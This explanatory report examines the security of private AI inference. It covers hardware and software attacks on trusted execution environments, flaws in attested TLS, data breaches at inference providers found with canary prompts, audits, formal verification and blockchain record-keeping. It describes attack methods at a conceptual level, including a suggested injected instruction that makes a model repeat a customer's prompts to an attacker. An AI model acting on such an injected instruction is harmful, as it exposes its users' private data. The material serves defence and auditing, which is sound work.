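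*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to replay old data on DDR5 as well. An interposer makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The attacker needs control of the host's software and brief physical access once to install the interposer. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

On Intel TDX, trusted firmware maintains the tables that map each virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. It fills a new table with empty entries before use. DDRop drops those writes, so old contents that the attacker has prepared stay in place, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address. The researchers used this access in two ways:

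- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, in which the host can read its memory in plaintext. They could only overwrite the debug setting with noise, because the victim's data is encrypted under a different key, but noise turns debug mode on half the time. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation looked unchanged.
- They started a virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. The hardware then signed the false measurement. This attack needs no stolen key.

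Intel offers a stronger mode, called cryptographic integrity, that blocks tampering with data encrypted under another machine's key. It would stop the debug attack but not the forged measurement, because in the forgery the attacker changes data encrypted under their own key.

The table compares the four interposer attacks.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained | Affected technology | Source |
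|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | About $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX attestation keys | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Keysight; Intel |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Plaintext access to SGX memory; false attestation for SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Keysight |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX and TDX attestation keys; signing keys from inside an SEV-SNP machine | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Chuang and colleagues |
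| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | Plaintext memory and false measurements on TDX; interference with SEV-SNP machines | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

### Attacks through software alone

Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. *Mior* (September 2026) describes a malicious hypervisor that reroutes the memory traffic of AMD's security processor while that processor sets up SEV-SNP. The security processor's checks pass, but critical protections remain off. The hypervisor can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE, an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities.

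TDXRay is the most direct attack on chatbot users. Before a model processes a prompt, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens by looking them up in memory. The host can't read that memory, but it can observe which parts the processor uses. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word this way, without breaking any encryption.

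Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the protected environment can prevent such leaks by following the company's guidelines. This work falls to the tokenizer's developer, so a buyer of private inference would do well to ask whether it has been done. For a weakness in its own code, the TDX module, Intel instead released firmware updates and rated the severity 7.0 out of 10.

### Checking one machine and talking to another

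An attestation is useful only if it comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Researchers have found two ways to separate the attestation from the TLS connection.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses diversion attacks, in which an attacker silently redirects a customer from the intended machine to another running identical protected software. Sakurai argues that diversion is harmful only if an attacker can physically tamper with the other machine.

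In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the customer and a genuine server. The customer sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to the server, and the attacker passes the server's fresh attestation back. The customer has checked a genuine machine but is sending encrypted data to the attacker. Sardar (2026) uses this example in a set of slides to show why a nonce alone is not enough.

Designers try to prevent relays by including something from the TLS connection in the attestation. In *Intra-handshake.fail*, a paper for the ESORICS 2026 security conference, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven such bindings with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The bindings used a random number from the TLS connection, an attestation nonce, a key derived early in the connection, the server's public key, or a combination of these. None prevented relay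 attacks. SC Media's July 2026 news report, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, names WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems. The seven tests concern relays, although the report introduces the work as being about diversion.

The result is less alarming if the attestation covers the server's public key, as in the lawyer's case, because the attacker then also needs the matching private key. Sakurai argues that a well-built system would lose that key only through a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) reply in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that a key can also be predictable. They point to a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success. They haven't shown that this flaw exposed a real attested service, but it weakens the assumption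 that only a physical attacker can get the key.

The researchers propose attesting after the connection is set up and including a secret that both ends have calculated. A relaying attacker shares one secret with the customer and a different one with the server, so the forwarded attestation no longer matches the customer's secret. The confidential computing company Privasys switched to this approach in September 2026. In the researchers' analysis that month, Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were still vulnerable. An earlier review of Meta's system by Trail of Bits had missed the relay attacks.

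*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a binding that wasn't among the seven. The attestation covers the one-time public value from which the server derives the connection's keys. An attacker who substitutes a different value gets caught, and one who forwards the genuine value can't calculate the keys. This seems sound as long as the matching secret stays inside the protected machine, but Sardar and colleagues hold that a binding must include a shared secret.

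The flaw received a severity score of 7.5, higher than those of several hardware attacks, and Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this conclusion, because TEE.fail and WireTap have no scores. The chip makers treat physical attacks like these as out of scope.

### Models split between a protected processor and an ordinary GPU

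A developer may want to run a secret model on a customer's device that has no confidential GPU. Several research designs keep a small part of the work in a protected processor and give the heavy multiplication to an ordinary GPU, which the device's owner can observe.

To hide a list of values *a*, the protected processor adds random noise *m* and sends *a* + *m* to the GPU. The GPU multiplies by the weights *W* and returns *aW* + *mW*. The processor then subtracts *mW* to get *aW*. But calculating *mW* for fresh noise takes as much work as calculating *aW* directly. Designers therefore prepare a few noise lists and their products with *W* in advance, and mix them in random proportions for each request.

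In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. If the stored lists are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), the third number in every mixture of them equals twice the first plus the second. An attacker can therefore subtract twice the first number of the masked data, and then the second, from the third. This cancels the noise and reveals the exact value of the same combination of the numbers in *a*. With 4,096 numbers and ten stored lists, there would be 4,086 independent combinations free of noise. A real attacker doesn't know the stored lists, but can work out the pattern by observing many requests.

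A team at Rutgers University attacked a design that shuffles the model's weights into a secret order. They recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in about six minutes, and showed that the method scales to models with 405 billion weights. They also defeated two systems, Soter and TSQP, that insert test questions with known answers into the GPU's work. Soter builds all its tests from ten stored examples, so an attacker can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

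Saini and colleagues assumed that the protected processor worked perfectly, so better chips of the same kind wouldn't help. Using fresh noise would help, but it would be slower. The result doesn't apply to services that run the whole model on a GPU in confidential mode.

### Should physical attacks count?

The chip makers' position predates the attacks. AMD's bulletin refers to the threat model in its 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP. Intel cites its own 2021 publication and says that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access. Intel therefore planned no CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM.

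Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader of his blog, disagrees. He writes that the main benefits of enclaves are protection from malicious code on the same system and evidence of what is running. He adds that a processor can hardly defend a whole computer against physical threats.

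Intel and AMD describe their chips accurately, but some companies that build services on those chips promise more. Chuang and colleagues note that the chip makers rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many applications use the chips to avoid trusting that operator. Cohere promises that not even the cloud operator can see a prompt in plaintext, which is hard to reconcile with the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks unless the operator also promises not to tamper with its own machines.

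Still, a physical attack is a much bigger step for a cloud company than reading an ordinary server's memory, because somebody has to go to the rack and install a device that a colleague might find. On fully patched machines, the protection remains useful against other customers, hackers who take over the host, and administrators who work remotely. Attacks such as Mior and TDXRay show that it sometimes fails against these attackers too, but the chip maker or the software's author can usually fix those flaws.

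The protection is weak against anyone who can open the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, people who tamper with parts during delivery, and authorities that compel access. The last group matters to users who want private AI to protect their chats from court orders, because a government might be able to order access to the machine that will process future ones.

The protection is weaker still when the attacker owns the server. Developers who put secret model weights on a customer's premises face this risk, as do blockchain projects that let anyone join with a machine at home.

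### Proof of location and better memory protection

Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the building the chip is in. *TEE Anchor* is one attempt to fill this gap. Each processor's signed attestation data includes a unique identifier. An organisation, such as a cloud company, signs a certificate for the identifier of every machine in its care, and the customer's software checks that the identifier in the attestation matches a certificate. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds.

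This would stop an attacker who breaks a server at home and presents it as part of a well-guarded data centre. A key stolen from the home server doesn't help, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the server's identifier, which the cloud company never signed.

Intel and AMD have related schemes for their own chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared registry of machines and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority of them must approve each machine before it is added.

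A certificate from the cloud company does not protect against the company's own staff. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. Customers who don't want to trust the operator would gain more from outside inspectors, though someone could still open the server a month after an inspection.

Better memory protection would address the cause. Encryption that changes with every write would defeat the ciphertext dictionaries of TEE.fail, and a check that each value is the latest one would defeat DDRop. Both protections would have to work across a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix.

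## Why have private AI services leaked data while the hardware worked?

Researchers have broken confidential hardware, mostly in laboratories. The leaks that AI services reported in 2026 came from intruders in providers' networks, resellers that logged the traffic passing through them, and mistakes in the software around the models. Some of the affected services used trusted execution environments, and their chips worked as designed.

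### Two million baited prompts

From July to November 2026, a team at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos ran an outside test of what happens to prompts after customers send them. It sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and hid unique bait in each one. The bait included web links, host names, passwords and keys to accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS (Cornelißen, *Dragos*, 2026). The credentials worked, but the AWS keys opened only empty accounts (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026).

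Security researchers call this kind of bait a canary token. People could learn a token only from the prompt that contained it, so anyone who used one had either read that prompt or got the token from someone who had.

On 19 November, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three inference providers. The earliest had begun in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the largest breach. Researchers had sent the provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every one of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived.

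Within hours, the thief was testing some of the keys and searching the accounts for more passwords. Dragos considers it almost certain that real customers' prompts were also stolen, because the providers handled them alongside the bait.

Some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. A provider that deletes every prompt after answering it still has to hold the prompt briefly in readable form, so an intruder who copies incoming traffic can take the prompt before it is deleted.

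Other leaks happened without a break-in, on a marketplace for AI inference where sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected the prompts. One seller, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. The same person tested an AWS key that Dragos had sent through a different company, which had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers. That company has since told Dragos that it stopped.

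An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links from more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models. For requests marked as zero data retention or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. Prompts from customers of American companies that host the lab's models also reached the lab. In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

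The Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts, including those from zero-retention requests, and opened them later. Kang (2026) describes this incident in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, along with one disclosed by Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion's supplier Fireworks AI had kept data even though its contract forbade it.

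OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company dropped three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. (An endpoint is roughly one model as one provider offers it.) The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the canary method to run such tests continuously and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

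### What the bait can measure

A used canary is strong evidence that one prompt leaked, but the study doesn't establish an overall leakage rate. The couple of hundred keys in the largest breach amount to about 0.01% of the two million prompts, but the attacker stole 100% of the requests that Dragos sent to that provider in those periods. Either percentage would be a misleading estimate for AI services in general, because it depends on how many prompts the team happened to send to each company and when.

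Canaries also miss anyone who reads a prompt without using the bait, so an untriggered canary is weak evidence that the prompt stayed private. A provider could store all prompts and train a model on them, or let its staff browse conversations, without triggering one.

A used canary also doesn't always identify who leaked it, because a prompt may pass through several companies on its way to a model. The team could trace the largest breach because it had sent each key only once and to only one provider. An opened link is more ambiguous evidence than a stolen password, because automatic scanners open links to look for malware. MiniMax gave an explanation of this kind, but a scanner that opens links later has still kept part of the prompt.

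Encryption to an attested environment should have stopped many of the leaks that Dragos found. An intruder where requests enter the provider's systems, or a reseller, would have copied only ciphertext. But according to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, one of the three dropped providers was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. TEE-based providers together carry 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day, so one provider out of three is more than their share of the traffic.

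### Phala's server in developer mode

In November 2026 Phala disclosed an incident in which an attacker could read inference requests. Kang says the TEE hardware functioned as designed. Miller, who reviews private AI services as a volunteer, reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get past systems outside the TEE's protection, and used Phala's monitoring dashboard to do it.

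A bypass mode lets programmers test a service during development without passing every security check, but it is dangerous on a machine that handles customers' prompts. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode. Miller concludes that the TEE, used properly, should have stopped the attack.

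This incident is therefore better evidence that the technology is difficult to operate than that the technology itself is flawed. One company in a group of three is also too small a sample to show that TEE-based services leak more than others. Phala probably suffered serious commercial damage, because OpenRouter had supplied most of its traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, and supplied none after 11 November.

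Customers might expect attestation to reveal a server in the wrong mode. It can do so only if the mode affects the measurement and some piece of software refuses to continue when the measurement is wrong. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined a route on which neither condition reliably held. Prompts went from Venice, an AI service that resells other companies' models, to a gateway that Phala ran inside a TEE. The gateway decrypted them and passed them to further protected machines over encrypted connections. Bednar confirmed that the first two steps of the chain worked, but also found several gaps:

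- The gateway ran a development version of its system image and assembled its program at start-up, so the attestation did not identify the exact code.
- Someone could add a key for remote administrator access, and the attestation wouldn't show whether this had happened.
- The approved settings allowed public logs and detailed error logs, which could contain fragments of failed requests.
- The gateway recorded whether the next machine had passed its check, but on Venice's route it did not stop if the check failed.
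- The attestation did not cover the serving software or the model's weights.

The fourth gap is perhaps the most surprising, because the check only keeps a record and never stops anything. The November intruder may not have used any of these gaps. Bednar still considers the arrangement much better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log, which seems fair for a customer who would otherwise have no evidence.

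Phala had a different kind of breach a few months earlier. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the interface customers use to manage their confidential virtual machines. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker used the flaw between 31 May and 1 June to change other people's machines. The attacker added a script that ran before the customer's program and may have read decrypted settings, where customers often keep passwords and keys. Phala reversed the changes and advised affected customers to replace the machines and the secrets.

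The management interface sat outside the protected machines but could change what ran inside them. If a platform measures the start-up script, a malicious script produces a different measurement. This difference protects the customer's secrets only if the system that releases them first compares the measurement with an approved value.

### NEAR AI's vulnerable serving software

The breach at NEAR AI, another company that sells private inference, raises more doubt about the technology because the protection was switched on. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. On 8 November an intruder could have observed the requests that one server was processing, including those in confidential mode. The company doesn't say that the intruder read them.

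Miller reconstructs the attack from NEAR AI's public code:

1. SGLang accepts a command for updating a model's weights. Handling that command can turn the data it receives into running code, so operators are supposed to protect it with an administrator password.
2. NEAR AI's configuration files never set that password.
3. A proxy, a program that sits in front of SGLang and passes on customers' requests, should have kept outsiders away from such commands. A bug in NEAR AI's proxy let an outside request through.
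4. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used this opening to run malicious code inside the protected environment.

NEAR AI's report mentions only the flaw in SGLang, while Miller attributes the missing password and the faulty proxy to the company. Miller's account also suggests that updating SGLang was not the only way to prevent the breach.

Customers could not have detected any of this through attestation. The measurement covers the software the machine loaded at startup, which was the version NEAR AI had approved, including the flaw and the missing password. Code that an intruder runs later does not change that measurement. The lawyer's laptop could have checked the signature, the measurement, the nonce and the key, found everything in order, and sent the merger agreement to a machine controlled by an intruder.

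From the first server, the intruder moved to less protected systems. They downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, and chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that did not run in a TEE. NEAR AI says it found no sign that the intruder opened conversations stored in the chat product or files uploaded to it. It replaced its credentials, repaired all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project.

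The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI has not named the affected versions of SGLang, which matters to every other company that uses the program. NEAR AI has also not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. The browser maker Brave runs some chats with its assistant, Leo, inside a TEE that NEAR AI operates, and NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of them.

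Volunteers came close to preventing the breach. A small company, teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had been publishing reviews of the software. In August it noted that SGLang's control commands needed no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. It later wrote that its audits had recorded this exposure. But teemoon hadn't noticed that one of the commands could run code, or that the proxy had a bug.

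### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

Meta had Trail of Bits audit WhatsApp's Private Processing before it launched. The firm's article *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees. In each of the four issues the article explains, a user's app could have accepted an attestation it should not have relied on.

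The system loaded a configuration file after taking its measurement, so changes to the file did not affect the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a line telling the operating system to load extra code into every program, and that code could have copied users' messages to another server. Meta now restricts what the file can contain and rejects settings of this kind.

The hypervisor also supplies a list of the machine's hardware, in ACPI tables, which the measurement did not include. A dishonest host could have listed a fake device that needed access to protected memory. The virtual machine would have granted that access, letting the host read messages or encryption keys. Meta wrote new start-up software that checks the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

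WhatsApp's check for firmware updates was also flawed. AMD regularly repairs flaws in the firmware of its security processor, and WhatsApp checked that each server had a recent version. But it took the version number from the firmware's own report, so an attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could have made it report a newer version. The app now reads the number from a certificate that AMD signs.

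Finally, the attestation did not show when the server had made it. An attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta added a nonce for each connection, which prevents such replays but not relay attacks. Trail of Bits recommends a stronger link, which ties the attestation to a value calculated from the messages that open the connection. SC Media reports that the standards group working on attested connections is now adding formal verification to its process.

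Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as low severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. Tests with malicious input or misbehaving components would have revealed many of the issues. Developers tend to test whether a system works for honest users, and an unmeasured configuration file causes those users no trouble.

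The audit is encouraging because it took place before the system handled anyone's messages. But it is a little worrying that it found flaws at Meta, which has far more security engineers than most companies that sell private inference. Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to contain the same kinds of flaws.

### Attested code and safe code

Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois has some evidence for that expectation. It audited six TEE-based AI inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In every example Kang gives, verification could succeed even though the service had not performed the computation the customer approved.

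One example is a mismatched model. A language model's weights are usually too large to build into the program, so the program loads them from a separate file. If it doesn't compare the file's hash with an approved value, the operator can supply a smaller model while the attestation remains correct. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this substitution by committing to the weights, and a TEE can also prevent it, but only if the program checks the hash.

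Unchecked generation settings are a similar problem. Because settings such as how randomly the model picks each word affect its output, an operator who can change them can change the answers without altering the code or the weights.

Some systems also lacked evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same inference. Unless the two attestation reports are linked, the genuine GPU could be in a different computer, as in the TEE.fail attack, while the prompt goes to an ordinary GPU.

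All of these problems arise because attestation identifies the code that is running but does not show whether that code is safe. Kang points out that an approved program could return the right answer while also writing the prompt to a log that the operator can read. Verification would succeed every time, and only someone who read the program would notice the leak.

Reading the program is harder than it sounds. In November 2026 the pseudonymous security researcher KTibow reported a weakness in Venice's end-to-end encryption, described by Miller. When a customer sends an encrypted prompt, the protected machine needs a public key to encrypt the answer. In Venice's system that key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's own server rewrites it on every request. An insider, or anyone who broke into that server, could replace the key with their own and read the answers.

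An attacker in that position might also get the earlier conversation. KTibow suggested inserting an instruction for the model to repeat everything it had received, which would put the customer's prompts into an answer the attacker could open. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the problem. The protected machine ran the code as written, and the mistake was in the design.

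### Publishing and auditing the code

NEAR AI responded to its breach partly by stressing that its code and configurations remain public. Teemoon needed those files to spot the missing password, and outsiders needed them to reconstruct the attack so quickly. But publishing them protects users only if a competent person reads them and the company acts on what that person finds.

Reviews of published source code also need reproducible builds, because otherwise the running program may differ from the code reviewed. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds for WhatsApp, but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

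*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to give customers some assurance when a company won't publish its source code. One protected environment compiles the secret source code and signs a certificate linking the source's hash to the finished program's measurement. Another runs automatic checks on the same source, such as searching for common mistakes or feeding the program random input, and signs a certificate of the results. Both certificates contain the source's hash, so a customer can conclude that the running program came from code that passed those checks, without seeing the code or the program.

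Imamura, who works for the Japanese confidential computing company Acompany, built a prototype that checks Python code with an existing security scanner. The idea seems useful, but the certificate is only as informative as the checks behind it. A scanner might flag a command that can run code, but it would be much less likely to discover that one company's configuration set no password for the command and that a bug in a separate proxy made it reachable. The certificates also depend on the hardware that signs them, which attackers with physical access have defeated.

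Professional auditors can trace such chains of mistakes, but few have examined this software. According to Miller, the only professional audit behind the services of NEAR AI, Phala and Venice was a 2025 review of dstack, the software kit they all build on. It didn't cover the serving software or the proxies. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in these systems, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Given how much teemoon found as a volunteer, a bounty would probably be good value.

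An audit covers the version the auditors saw, and serving software changes often. Reviewers can compare later versions with the attestations a service has published, especially if public logs record what ran each day. Bednar mentions that Miller already probes about twenty confidential-inference services daily and compares what their attestations prove with what the companies claim.

Canary prompts complement this work because they test what happens to the data without requiring anyone to understand the code. The Dragos study exposed an attack on a TEE-based provider without starting from a review of its software. Customers could cheaply send such prompts themselves, through the same route as their real ones.

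### Proving what the software does with data

Tests and reviews can miss things. In December 2026, Kang presented Confine, a project that uses formal verification to establish how inference software handles private data. The developers specify precisely what the program must never do, then prove mathematically that it never does so in any execution that their model of the program covers. Attestation then shows the customer that the verified program is running.

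Confine consists of two systems built in different ways. Verity is a service designed to be verified. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, and its proof covers both correct inference and data privacy. A successful response can depend only on the current request and the approved model, and it returns only through the requesting customer's encrypted channel.

The first condition rules out an error that ordinary memory protection would miss. While a model writes, the program stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Suppose Alice sends a medical record and the program later reuses the same memory for Bob. If it reads a few of Alice's leftover entries, her record could influence Bob's answer, even though the program never reads outside its own memory. Verity's proof excludes this error for every request it covers, whereas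 a test would catch it only if it happened to use the right sequence of customers and text lengths.

Bastion, developed with the company Intrinsic Technologies, uses an unmodified copy of llama2.c, a small open-source program for running Llama 2 models. The researchers proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and can send output only to one designated private channel. Because the proof concerns the compiled program, customers don't have to trust that the compiler translated the source code faithfully. The proof also holds for any weights in the format of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, so nobody has to repeat it after the model is retrained.

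For the programs they cover, such proofs would be much stronger evidence than an audit. A hidden line of code that logs prompts to a file would make Bastion's theorem false, so the theorem would have no valid proof.

But Bastion's guarantee is narrower than Verity's. Bastion restricts where the program can write, but doesn't establish that the answer is correct. Its guarantee also ends at the private channel, so the software that reads from that channel still has to encrypt the answer and send it to the right person. Both systems depend on the assumptions in their proofs being true and on the hardware not leaking secrets.

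The larger obstacle is scale, since Verity's model is tiny compared with those behind commercial chatbots. A program like llama2.c also lacks most of the features that make commercial serving software fast but hard to verify, such as handling many customers at once on several GPUs. SGLang has these features, but its developers keep changing them, so a proof about one version would need more work to cover the next.

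## What does a blockchain add to an AI system?

AI products use blockchains mainly to show that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, and to hold a deposit that a provider loses if someone catches it cheating.

### Checking one record among a million

Suppose a lender's AI model makes a million loan decisions in a month. Posting every decision on a public chain would be expensive and expose the applicants' data. The lender can instead put the records in a Merkle tree and post only the root, a hash of typically 32 bytes.

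A year later, an applicant takes the lender to court over a refusal. The lender hands over the record and 20 hashes, and the court's expert checks them:

1. She hashes the record.
2. She combines the result with the first of the 20 hashes, which belongs to the neighbouring record, and hashes the pair. The new value covers two records.
3. She combines that value with the next hash, which covers the neighbouring pair, to get a value covering four records.
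4. She continues in the same way, doubling the number of records each time. After 20 steps, the value covers up to 2²⁰ records, or 1,048,576, and she compares it with the root on the chain.

The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. If the lender had changed one character of the record, the last value would not match the root.

A match shows that the record existed by the time the chain confirmed the root and has not changed since. It does not show when the lender wrote the record, so a lender could write a record in March, date it January and post the root in March.

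A match also doesn't show that the lender recorded only one decision. The lender could put both an approval and a refusal for the same applicant into the tree, then reveal whichever one suits it. To prevent this, the system has to give each application a single fixed place in the tree.

As with OriginStamp's timestamps, the hash doesn't show that the record was true. Oracles, which are services that supply blockchain programs with outside data, don't solve this. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

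The file itself may also be gone. Nobody can rebuild a record from its hash, so somebody still has to store the million records and enough of the tree to produce the 20 hashes.

A company can post the hash of one model on a blockchain and run a different model. To show that the model it runs matches the posted hash, it needs a zero-knowledge proof tied to that hash, or a trusted execution environment that checks the hash of the weights it loads.

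### Permanent records and the right to erasure

A blockchain's permanence is a problem when a record concerns a person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and organisations must erase data they no longer need. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines state that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the rules. An organisation that made no plans for deletion may have to delete the whole blockchain.

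The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats a hash of personal data as personal data, so posting hashes instead of the data doesn't automatically avoid data protection obligations. The EDPB also generally considers a plain hash too weak for a public chain. For example, a century has only about 36,500 dates, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the one that matches a hashed date of birth.

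The lender can prevent such guessing by adding a long, secret random number to each record before hashing it. To erase a record, the lender deletes the record and its random number. Nobody can then connect the remaining hash to the applicant, unless the hash function fails or someone kept a copy. The other 999,999 records can still be checked, because checking them may require the deleted record's hash but never the record itself.

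The guidelines are not entirely consistent about whether this is enough. The EDPB includes keyed hashes, which also depend on a secret, among the better forms for data that must go on a chain, but elsewhere it advises against recording personal data there in hashed form. It is more positive about perfectly hiding commitments, which reveal nothing about the data however much computing power an attacker has. A cautious company would probably use these commitments and post only the root.

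A wallet address, which identifies an account on a blockchain, can also be personal data if it leads back to a person. If an AI service posted each record from the customer's own account, it would leave a trace of the customer that it couldn't erase. The company can avoid this by posting one root a month from its own account.

Erasure also destroys evidence. Once the lender deletes the refusal and its random number, the applicant can't use the chain to prove what the record said. Companies therefore need rules for keeping disputed records until the dispute ends.

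In its report on the consultation over its 2025 draft guidelines, the EDPB (2026) rejects the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR. Some respondents had complained that the draft would "ban Bitcoin". The EDPB also kept its preference for permissioned blockchains, in which an authority decides who may take part, because they make it easier to identify who is responsible for the data. The guidelines are not law, but companies have good reason to follow them because the authorities that issued them handle complaints.

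### When a simpler log is enough

The EDPB recommends that organisations look at other tools if they don't need a blockchain's strong integrity. One option is a transparency log, a public append-only log that a single operator can run without a cryptocurrency. Web browsers use such logs to help detect wrongly issued website certificates, and Apple uses one to list software releases for its Private Cloud Compute.

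A transparency log can use the same kind of Merkle tree as the lender. The operator adds records and regularly signs and publishes a new root. A short list of hashes shows that a record is in the log, and another shows that the new tree contains all the old records unchanged. An operator who altered an old record couldn't produce the second list.

The operator could still keep two logs and show one to the applicant and the other to the regulator. Independent organisations called witnesses make this harder. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last root that witness signed, and readers reject any root without enough witness signatures.

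This would give the lender's applicants much of the assurance of a public chain, and adding a record would cost almost nothing. The main difference is that the log's operator can refuse a record or shut the log down, while a public chain is harder to stop. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other chains have had repeated ones.

A blockchain makes more sense when many organisations that distrust each other need to write to the same record and cannot agree on who should run it. It also makes sense when strangers want automatic payments. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold a deposit and pay it out under fixed rules without a bank.

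Even for payments, a blockchain is often convenient rather than necessary. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, built a system for checking AI results that uses Ethereum to store commitments, enforce deadlines and hold deposits, but they write that a trusted central coordinator could do the same job. Payments between AI agents are another proposed use, but the technology is immature. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final.

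### Settling a dispute by recomputing one step

Suppose a smart contract holds a provider's deposit, and a customer says the provider's answer is false. Rerunning the model inside the contract to check would be far too expensive. Users pay for a contract's calculations in a unit called gas. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) estimates that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of whole numbers would use over 3 billion gas, far more than an Ethereum block allows.

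Their solution is optimistic verification, which accepts a result unless someone disputes it in time:

1. The provider runs the model and posts the answer, backed by a deposit.
2. During a challenge period, anyone who has the model and the prompt can rerun it and compare the answers.
3. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final.
4. If a checker objects and puts down a deposit, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step.
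5. The smart contract recomputes that step, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

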